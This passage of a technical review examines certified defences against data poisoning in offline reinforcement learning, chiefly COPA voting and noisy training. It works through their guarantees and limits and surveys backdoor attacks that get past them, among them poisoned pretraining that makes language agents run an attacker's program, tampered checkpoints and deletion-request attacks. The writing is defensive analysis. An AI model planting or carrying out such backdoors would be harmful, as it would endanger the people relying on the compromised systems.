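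The return bound is also an average over training runs. A bound of 8 would still hold if half the poisoned runs produced policies that score 16 and the other half produced policies that score 0. The return bound applies to a single instance acting alone, while the action certificate applies to the vote. In COPA, both guarantees apply to the same aggregated policy.

### Two defences on the same log

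Liu and colleagues compared the action thresholds of the two methods by training both on new logs of two million transitions per game. The COPA policies used the PARL vote with 50 partitions. The table shows the DQN results.

| Game | Defence | Average return | Mean threshold, trajectories | Mean threshold, transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | None | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 | 128.1 |
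| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 145.5 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 160.0 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | – |
| Breakout | None | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | – |

The fairest comparison is between policies that play about equally well. In Freeway, noise level 2 gives nearly six times COPA's threshold at a slightly higher return. Both defences reduce the return by a little under a fifth relative to the unprotected policy.

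In Breakout, noise level 1.5 gives a threshold of 7.6 against COPA's 6.6, but at a slightly lower return, so the results are close to a tie. With the C51 algorithm, Liu and colleagues treat the same noise level as comparable, but the noisy policies scored only 270.4 against COPA's 330.1, so their higher threshold of 9.3 against 6.3 does not show an improvement at equal return. At noise level 1, the noisy policies scored 369.0 with a threshold of 3.9. Interpolating linearly between these two results gives a threshold of about 6 at COPA's return, which is no improvement over COPA.

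Liu and colleagues also report thresholds about five times larger than COPA's, but they are comparing the highest threshold in any state. For DQN, the maximum was 66 against COPA's 13 in Freeway and 99 against 25 in Breakout, where 25 is the most that COPA's 50 partitions allow. The averages are a better guide to a typical decision.

The method has a clearer advantage against an attacker who edits single transitions. COPA has no separate certificate for this, but a COPA threshold of 10 covers any five altered transitions. The Freeway policies trained with noise tolerated about 145 altered transitions on average. In Breakout the average was only 7.9, still more than the three that COPA's threshold would cover.

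The re-run also used far fewer episodes per Freeway subpolicy, about 20 compared with 2,400 in the 2022 experiments, yet COPA's vote still earned 82 per cent of the unprotected return. Each episode has about 2,000 transitions, so the result may not carry over to hospital stays of at most 120 steps.

### Seventy trajectories against ten

The headline percentages concern the return bound. For Freeway, Liu and colleagues report that their bound still guarantees at least half of the return with 7.17 per cent of trajectories poisoned, and that COPA's gives the same guarantee with 0.008 per cent. The first figure is about 900 times the second. Their conference slides repeat the comparison without giving the size of either log.

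The COPA figure of 0.008 per cent fits the log of 121,892 trajectories that Wu and colleagues used in 2022. It cannot come from the new Freeway log, which has 976 trajectories, because 0.008 per cent of 976 is less than a tenth of one trajectory. The Breakout percentages also come from two different logs.

| Game | Method | Share poisoned | Trajectories in the log | Trajectories poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
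| Freeway | Noisy training | 7.17% | 976 | 70 |
| Freeway | COPA | 0.008% | 121,892 | 10 |
| Breakout | Noisy training | 2.05% | 3,648 | 75 |
| Breakout | COPA | 0.0075% | 209,049 | 16 |

In numbers of trajectories, the noisy method tolerates about seven times as much poisoning in Freeway and five times as much in Breakout.

The choice of log can greatly change a threshold expressed as a percentage, as COPA's own action thresholds show. In Freeway with DQN, the average threshold fell from 16.8 trajectories on the 2022 log to 10.1 on the new one, but as a share of the log it increased 75-fold, from 0.014 per cent to 1.03 per cent.

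A percentage has some meaning as a measure for noisy training. If each update draws a fixed number of trajectories, doubling the log halves the chance that any particular one is drawn, so the method should tolerate about twice as many bad trajectories over the same number of updates. On a log the size of COPA's, noisy training might therefore certify against many more than 70 bad trajectories. But the number COPA tolerates can also grow with the log if the defender adds partitions, and the 2022 experiments kept the number of partitions at 50. A fair test would compute both methods' return bounds on the same log, with each method tuned to the log's size.

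The two conventions for counting alterations also affect this comparison. If both are taken at face value, the noisy method's advantage in Freeway is 70 to 5 against an attacker who alters trajectories and 70 to 10 against one who only adds them. The first ratio holds only if the privacy calculation covers an alteration as one change. Such calculations often consider only additions and removals, so an alteration would count as two changes, a removal and an addition.

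Even the counts refer to different guarantees. COPA's bound holds with certainty for the first 400 steps of one Freeway game, while the noisy method gives a statistical bound on the average return over full games.

### A running robot under attack

Liu and colleagues also tested the return bound on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running. Its actions are continuous, so COPA cannot be used. They trained the policies with Implicit Q-Learning on a log of 2,000 trajectories. Without noise, the policies earned an average return of 96.5. Noise levels of 1, 2 and 3 reduced it to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4, a smaller proportional loss than in Freeway at each level.

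They then attacked the policies trained at noise level 2 by falsifying the rewards in some of the trajectories. One attack replaced each reward with a random number between −1 and 1, and the other reversed its sign.

| Attack | Poisoned trajectories | Average return | Lowest return in 150 runs | Return bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 200 | 79.7 | 76.5 | 48.8 |
| Random rewards | 400 | 75.9 | 72.0 | 23.2 |
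| Reversed rewards | 200 | 68.5 | 61.3 | 48.8 |
| Reversed rewards | 400 | 61.0 | 56.4 | 23.2 |

Reversing the rewards in a fifth of the log reduced the return by 30 per cent, while the bound allows for a loss of 73 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe the bound as conservative because it covers the worst case. But the attacks they tested are simple and leave the states and actions unchanged, so a better attack might cause a loss closer to the bound. The experiment also doesn't show how much the noise helped, because they report no results for an unprotected policy under the same attacks.

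### Doubts about the privacy calculation

All these certificates depend on how the privacy loss grows with the number of bad records, and the method used to calculate that growth strongly affects the result. For the Freeway policies at noise level 2, the mean trajectory threshold was 58.7 with Rényi privacy and 0.7 with ordinary $(\epsilon, \delta)$ privacy. COPA's was 10.1.

In May 2026, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* reported an error in this step in an earlier paper from the same team. The earlier paper, *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023), used the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism to certify image classifiers. Its theorem for $r$ bad records accounted for the higher chance that at least one of them enters an update, but still assumed a total push of at most $C$. If three bad records enter the same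 update, their total push can reach $3C$. The corrected theorem divides the noise level by $r$, which can shrink the certificates considerably.

It is unclear whether the error affects the offline policies. Liu and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for their basic guarantee, but they don't give the formula they used for several records.

A rough calculation suggests that the trajectory thresholds need checking in any case. Suppose each update draws about 32 of the 976 Freeway trajectories, which is one reading of the reported batch size. If 59 trajectories are bad, about two of them enter each update and can together shift it by $2C$. At noise level 2, that equals one standard deviation of the noise. The shifts add up across updates while the noise partly cancels out, so after 100 updates the total shift is about ten standard deviations of the accumulated noise. That is too large for the noise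 to mask, so a correct calculation could not certify anything near 59.

If each update drew only one trajectory, a threshold of 59 could hold for up to about 1,000 updates. Liu and colleagues don't report how many updates they used, so readers can't tell from the paper whether it holds in their experiments.

The transition thresholds look more plausible. If 145 of the two million transitions in the log were bad and each update used 32, a bad one would turn up about once in 430 updates. After 100,000 updates, the bad transitions' total effect would still be less than half a standard deviation.

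### Treating a vote as a privacy mechanism

The 2026 paper also shows that partitioning fits the same theory. Imagine picking one of $u$ partitions at random and training on it. A poisoning size of $K$ changes at most $K$ partitions, so it changes the probability of any outcome by at most $K/u$. This is differential privacy with $\epsilon = 0$ and $\delta = K/u$. Putting these values into the action test gives

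$$p_1 - \frac{K}{u} \ >\ p_2 + \frac{K}{u},$$

which is COPA's rule, apart from ties, that the vote margin must exceed $2K$.

The paper deals only with classifiers, but the same reasoning suggests a return bound that needs no noise and no tree search. Suppose the deployed policy picks one of its $u$ subpolicies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Its return is the average of the subpolicies' returns. Poisoning of size $K$ can ruin at most $K$ of them, so if returns are never negative,

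$$J(\pi') \ \ge\ \frac{1}{u}\sum_{i \notin B} J(\pi_i),$$

where $B$ contains the $K$ subpolicies with the highest returns. This holds in random environments, with continuous actions and for episodes of any length, although the defender must still estimate the subpolicies' returns by playing episodes.

If 50 subpolicies each averaged 16 points in Freeway, the bound at a poisoning size of 25 would be 8, half of the clean return. Those 25 trajectories are more than the 10 that COPA-SEARCH could tolerate for part of a game, but fewer than the 70 reported for noisy training. However, a subpolicy chosen at random usually plays worse than the vote, because the others no longer outvote one that failed to learn.

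## Attacks the certificates do not cover

The certificates from voting and from noisy training apply only when the attacker alters a limited number of records and nothing else. An attacker may alter more records, tamper with something that all the subpolicies share, or interfere once the policy is running. Researchers have demonstrated all three kinds of attack, mostly on policies that had no certificate.

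### More poison than the threshold allows

With 50 partitions and the simple vote, an attacker who controls 26 subpolicies decides every action. If one forged trajectory is enough to control a subpolicy, this takes 26 trajectories, or about 0.02 per cent of the 121,892 in the original Freeway log. An attacker needs fewer subpolicies to change an action when the vote is close. In Breakout, where the average threshold was about 2, controlling three could change the action in a typical state.

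The proof assumes that one forged trajectory is enough to control a subpolicy, but nobody seems to have tested whether one realistic trajectory can do this to a deep neural network. Each Freeway subpolicy trained on about 2,400 trajectories, so a single forged one would be 0.04 per cent of its data. Published attacks on offline datasets have mostly altered much larger shares.

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) replaced 10 per cent of the transitions in datasets for three simulated robots and a simulated car. Policies trained on the altered data acted badly whenever a small trigger appeared in their observations. Across nine offline learning algorithms, the return fell by an average of 3.4 per cent when the trigger was absent. When it appeared for 20 time steps, the return fell by 47 to 65 per cent, depending on the task.

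Gong and colleagues altered 10 per cent of the transitions, chosen at random, so the chance that a 1,000-step episode contained no altered transitions was $0.9^{1000}$, which is practically zero. The attack therefore altered almost every trajectory, far more than any trajectory threshold could cover. It also far exceeded the thresholds for single transitions. The Freeway policies that Liu and colleagues trained with noise tolerated about 145 altered transitions out of two million, while altering 10 per cent of that log would change 200,000.

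Later attacks used less poison. *CS-GBA* (2026) poisons no more than 5 per cent of the data. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) cut performance by 90 per cent by changing 1 per cent of the data, with distortions of only 5 per cent. In a log of a million transitions, 1 per cent would fit into ten episodes of 1,000 steps, but the attack may touch many more because it targets behaviour that is rare in the log, wherever it occurs. Rewriting only ten episodes would be a poisoning size of 20, which a unanimous vote of 50 could withstand.

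COPA counts an episode as altered even if the change is tiny, so the small distortions used by Qiu and colleagues could push the number of altered episodes past a COPA threshold while every record still looks plausible.

Beyond the threshold, the value of voting depends on how much data an attacker must poison to capture one subpolicy. Suppose it takes 1 per cent of a policy's training data. The attacker would have to poison about 1,219 episodes to capture a single policy trained on the whole Freeway log. The vote would be easier to defeat, because the attacker needs to capture only 26 of the 50 subpolicies, which takes about 634 episodes.

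If capture instead takes a fixed number of bad episodes, however large the dataset, the vote forces the attacker to poison 26 times as many episodes. The earlier finding that 250 documents could compromise language models of very different sizes suggests that a fixed number may be enough, but those models learn from text, not rewards. Poisoning offline policies trained on logs of several sizes could show which assumption is more accurate.

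### Triggers in states nobody tested

As with image classifiers, COPA's guarantee about single actions covers hidden triggers in principle, because a state that contains a trigger is treated like any other state. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) defines the certified poisoning size at the input that carries the trigger. For a policy, the relevant threshold is therefore the one for the triggered state.

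The defender has probably never evaluated the state that the attacker targets. Suppose 45 of 50 subpolicies vote to brake at an ordinary junction, and braking wins ties. The threshold is then 20 forged episodes. With an unfamiliar sticker on the road sign, only 28 vote to brake, and the threshold drops to 3. Four forged episodes could be enough to stop the car from braking when the sticker is there, although the defender measured a threshold of 20 at that junction in every test.

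Triggers can be easy to miss. The one in the *BAFFLE* driving task was a white patch covering less than 1 per cent of the image, and those in the robot tasks set three sensor readings to ordinary values. Further training on clean data changed the poisoned policies' performance under the trigger by between −0.9 and 8.1 per cent. Two standard methods for detecting poisoned data also did badly, with average F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) moved from simulation to a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, using printable triggers.

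COPA partly addresses triggers because its vote gives a threshold in every state the policy meets, including triggered ones. A defender who has a reliable limit on the number of bad trajectories can check the threshold before each action and switch to a safe default when the threshold is below that limit. This check would catch any attack that changes an action, because such an attack leaves a threshold smaller than the number of bad trajectories it used. The attacker could still use triggers to force the safe default, and a car in fast traffic may not have a safe default.

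COPA-SEARCH's return bound covers only the environment it searched, and adding a trigger later changes that environment. The return bound from noisy training compares clean and poisoned policies in the same environment, including one that contains a trigger. If a sticker on a road sign would not disturb a policy trained on clean data, the clean return is the same with or without the sticker, and so is the bound. The defender cannot check whether an unknown trigger would disturb a clean policy, but they can test clean policies with many harmless-looking objects.

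### One source with many trajectories

Counting trajectories makes sense if each one takes the attacker some effort to falsify, but a contributor who uploads 1,000 trajectories can falsify all of them about as easily as one. Gong and colleagues point out that almost anyone can contribute a dataset to an open-source community. Zhou and colleagues assumed a malicious data provider or processor, and found that an attacker with access to 1 per cent of the data did 86 per cent as well as one with access to all of it.

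Hashing by source, as in the earlier example of clinics, makes the threshold a number of bad sources instead of bad trajectories, but it can also lower the threshold. If 12 clinics supplied a hospital log, at most 12 partitions would contain any data, and no threshold could exceed 6. If the largest clinic supplied 40 per cent of the stays, those stays would still produce only one vote. Clinics also treat different patients in different ways, so their subpolicies would probably agree less than subpolicies trained on a random mixture.

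The defender must also verify who the sources are, because one person with 26 accounts would count as 26 sources. Partitioning by source does not protect against a fault that all the sources share, such as logging software that records every dose wrongly. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a related danger for AI agents, in which an attacker poisons the environment where an agent collects its training data, so the agent can learn false lessons even from accurate logs.

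A single contributor can also attack through deletion requests. In *UBA-ORL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a contributor who uploads one batch of episodes that teaches a bad response to a trigger and another that masks that response. The contributor later asks the service to delete the masking batch, and the bad response can then emerge. The masking did not always work. In one configuration, the trigger cut the return by 26 per cent even before the deletion.

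A COPA certificate can cover both stages if the poisoning size includes every episode in both batches and the defender retrains from scratch after the deletion. Partitioning reduces the retraining, because only the subpolicies that used the deleted episodes need it. Faster "unlearning" methods adjust the finished policy until it behaves roughly as if it had been trained without the deleted data. COPA's proof does not apply to the adjusted policy, because it may still depend on those data. The attack works only if a contributor can delete one batch and keep another, so a service could prevent it by deleting all of a contributor's data at once.

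### Components that every subpolicy shares

The vote limits an attack only if the subpolicies learn separately. A scaling constant computed from the whole log can carry poison into every partition, as the earlier example of a forged reward showed. Tuning can do the same. Suppose the defender compares two learning rates by their average score across all the partitions and trains every subpolicy with the better one. If the scores are close, one forged episode could reverse the choice and change all 50 subpolicies.

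The defender can prevent poisoned data from influencing the choice of settings by choosing them on separate, trusted data. The defender can also train the subpolicies with every setting on the list, and certify an action only if each version of the vote chooses it with a high enough threshold. The certificate then holds whichever setting the poisoned data favors, but this requires much more training.

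A pretrained network is harder to check. The best evidence that poison from pretraining can survive later training comes from language agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned to link a trigger to a command that would download and run an attacker's program. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

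When the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. The rate for a model with 0.6 billion parameters was 13.1 per cent. A rare string of symbols worked much less well as a trigger, reaching 10.5 per cent in the largest model. The attack still had some effect when only 0.0005 per cent of the text was poisoned. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary inputs, so capability tests did not reveal the problem.

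An image network for a car might not behave like a language model. But if 50 subpolicies started from one poisoned network, they could all respond to the trigger in the same way. The vote would then be unanimous for an action the attacker had chosen, and the threshold would be 25, the highest possible.

This is awkward because pretraining is also one of the most promising ways to make small partitions work, as the experiments with software tools showed. A compromise would be to use several pretrained networks from independent suppliers. With five networks, each shared by ten subpolicies, one bad network could change ten votes, so an action with a margin of more than 20 would still be safe. If the log were also poisoned, each unit of poisoning size would require two more votes of margin.

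### Tampering with the trained policy or the code

An attacker may also leave the data alone and alter the trained model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security report, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run malicious code. The closest evidence for offline policies is *TrojanTO*, in which Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) implanted triggers in finished policies without access to the original training data, using poisoned trajectories equal to 0.3 per cent of a dataset. They consider this attack more realistic than altering 10 per cent of the data before training, as *BAFFLE* does.

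If someone alters the policy after training, the original log may still be clean, with a poisoning size of zero. Any certificate for the log still holds, but it applies to the trained policy and not to the altered one that someone deployed.

Voting gives some protection against altered checkpoints, by the same counting argument. If an attacker replaces $K$ of the 50 saved subpolicies, at most $K$ votes change. But an attacker who can replace one file on a server can probably replace the others too, or change the program that counts the votes.

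Because COPA's training is deterministic, an independent party can perform a better check by retraining a few subpolicies from their partitions and comparing them with the deployed copies. If the software and hardware reproduce the calculations exactly, any difference reveals tampering. The check would miss malicious code that both parties used for training, which Wu and colleagues exclude from their guarantee.

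### Interference while the policy is running

A policy trained on clean data can still fail if someone changes what it observes. *CROP*, the earlier work by Wu and colleagues from which COPA-SEARCH takes its tree search, certifies actions against small changes of this kind. It adds random noise to the current observation many times, averages the policy's estimated value for each action, and takes the action with the highest average. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averages for the best action and the runner-up, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The action stays the same as long as the observation moves by no more than

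$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the observation.

If $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_2 = 0.5$, then $r$ is about $0.42\sigma$. The white patch in the *BAFFLE* driving task covers 4 by 4 pixels in three colours, or 48 numbers. If each changes by half the range of brightness, the observation moves by $0.5\sqrt{48}$, or about 3.5. Covering the patch would require a noise level $\sigma$ of about 8, which is eight times the range of brightness and would destroy the image. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) makes the more general point that certificates against small changes to an input do not cover physical triggers.

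*CROP* also assumes that the environment behaves as expected. If a road is icier than it was in the simulator, COPA's thresholds still hold in each state because they concern only which action the policy chooses, but the return bounds do not hold because the same actions lead to different results.

### Guarantees for both stages at once

Separate certificates for poisoned data and altered observations do not protect against an attacker who combines the two attacks. COPA may show that poisoning up to some limit cannot change the action in a state $s$, and CROP may show that the clean policy takes the same action in every state close to $s$. But the poisoning limit may be lower in one of those nearby states. The attacker could then poison the log just enough to change the action there, and alter the observation of $s$ to match that state.

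*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* gives a joint guarantee for classifiers that combine partitioning with noise on the test input. Let $\delta_b$ be the most by which the allowed change to the input can shift the probability of any outcome, once the noise is added. With $u$ partitions and a poisoning size of $K$, the two attacks together can shift it by at most

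$$\delta_c = \frac{K}{u} + \left(1 - \frac{K}{u}\right)\delta_b.$$

The attacker controls a randomly chosen partition with probability at most $K/u$. If the attacker does not control it, only the change to the input matters. In its simplest form, the test certifies a label if the label's average vote share under noise exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2\delta_c$.

Suppose there are 50 partitions, the poisoning size is 5, and the attacker can move the input by a quarter of the noise level. Then $K/u$ is 0.1, $\delta_b$ is about 0.1 and $\delta_c$ is about 0.19, so the winner needs a lead of about 19 votes, compared with about 10 against the poisoning alone.

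*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines noise with random subsamples of the training data. Its certificate covers attacks within set limits on the number of altered training images, the size of each alteration and the size of the trigger. On images of the digits 1 and 7, the method certified more than 45 per cent of test images with 2 per cent of the training set altered. An earlier method that used noise without subsampling certified nothing useful when more than 0.5 per cent was altered.

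This method would be less helpful for logged episodes. Its certificate covers attackers who replace records, but not those who add or remove them, and much of its advantage comes from assuming a limit on how far each record can change. An attacker who can forge whole episodes is not bound by that limit. In a test without triggers on all ten digits, doubling the allowed change made the certificate almost the same as that of ordinary bagging, which assumes no limit. The method also takes a lot of computation: Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 classifiers for the digit experiments.

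Both joint guarantees exist only for classifiers. The formula for partitions should also apply to a single action, since a subpolicy maps an observation to an action much as a classifier maps an image to a label. A joint bound on return would be harder because it would need a search over every action that the poisoning and the altered observations could cause together. Nobody appears to have built one.

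### Stable but wrong

If the clean data are misleading, COPA's action guarantee can apply to a bad decision. Suppose doctors gave vasopressin early mainly to patients who looked gravely ill in ways the records did not capture. More of those patients would die, so the drug would appear harmful even if it helped them. Hashing would spread the misleading stays across all 50 partitions, and every subpolicy might learn to withhold the drug.

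The threshold would then be close to 25. It would be just as high if the subpolicies had all learned correct behavior from good records, or if an attacker had gained control of them all. More partitions would not help the hospital distinguish these cases, because each partition would contain the same flaw. The hospital would need evidence from outside the log, such as a clinical trial.
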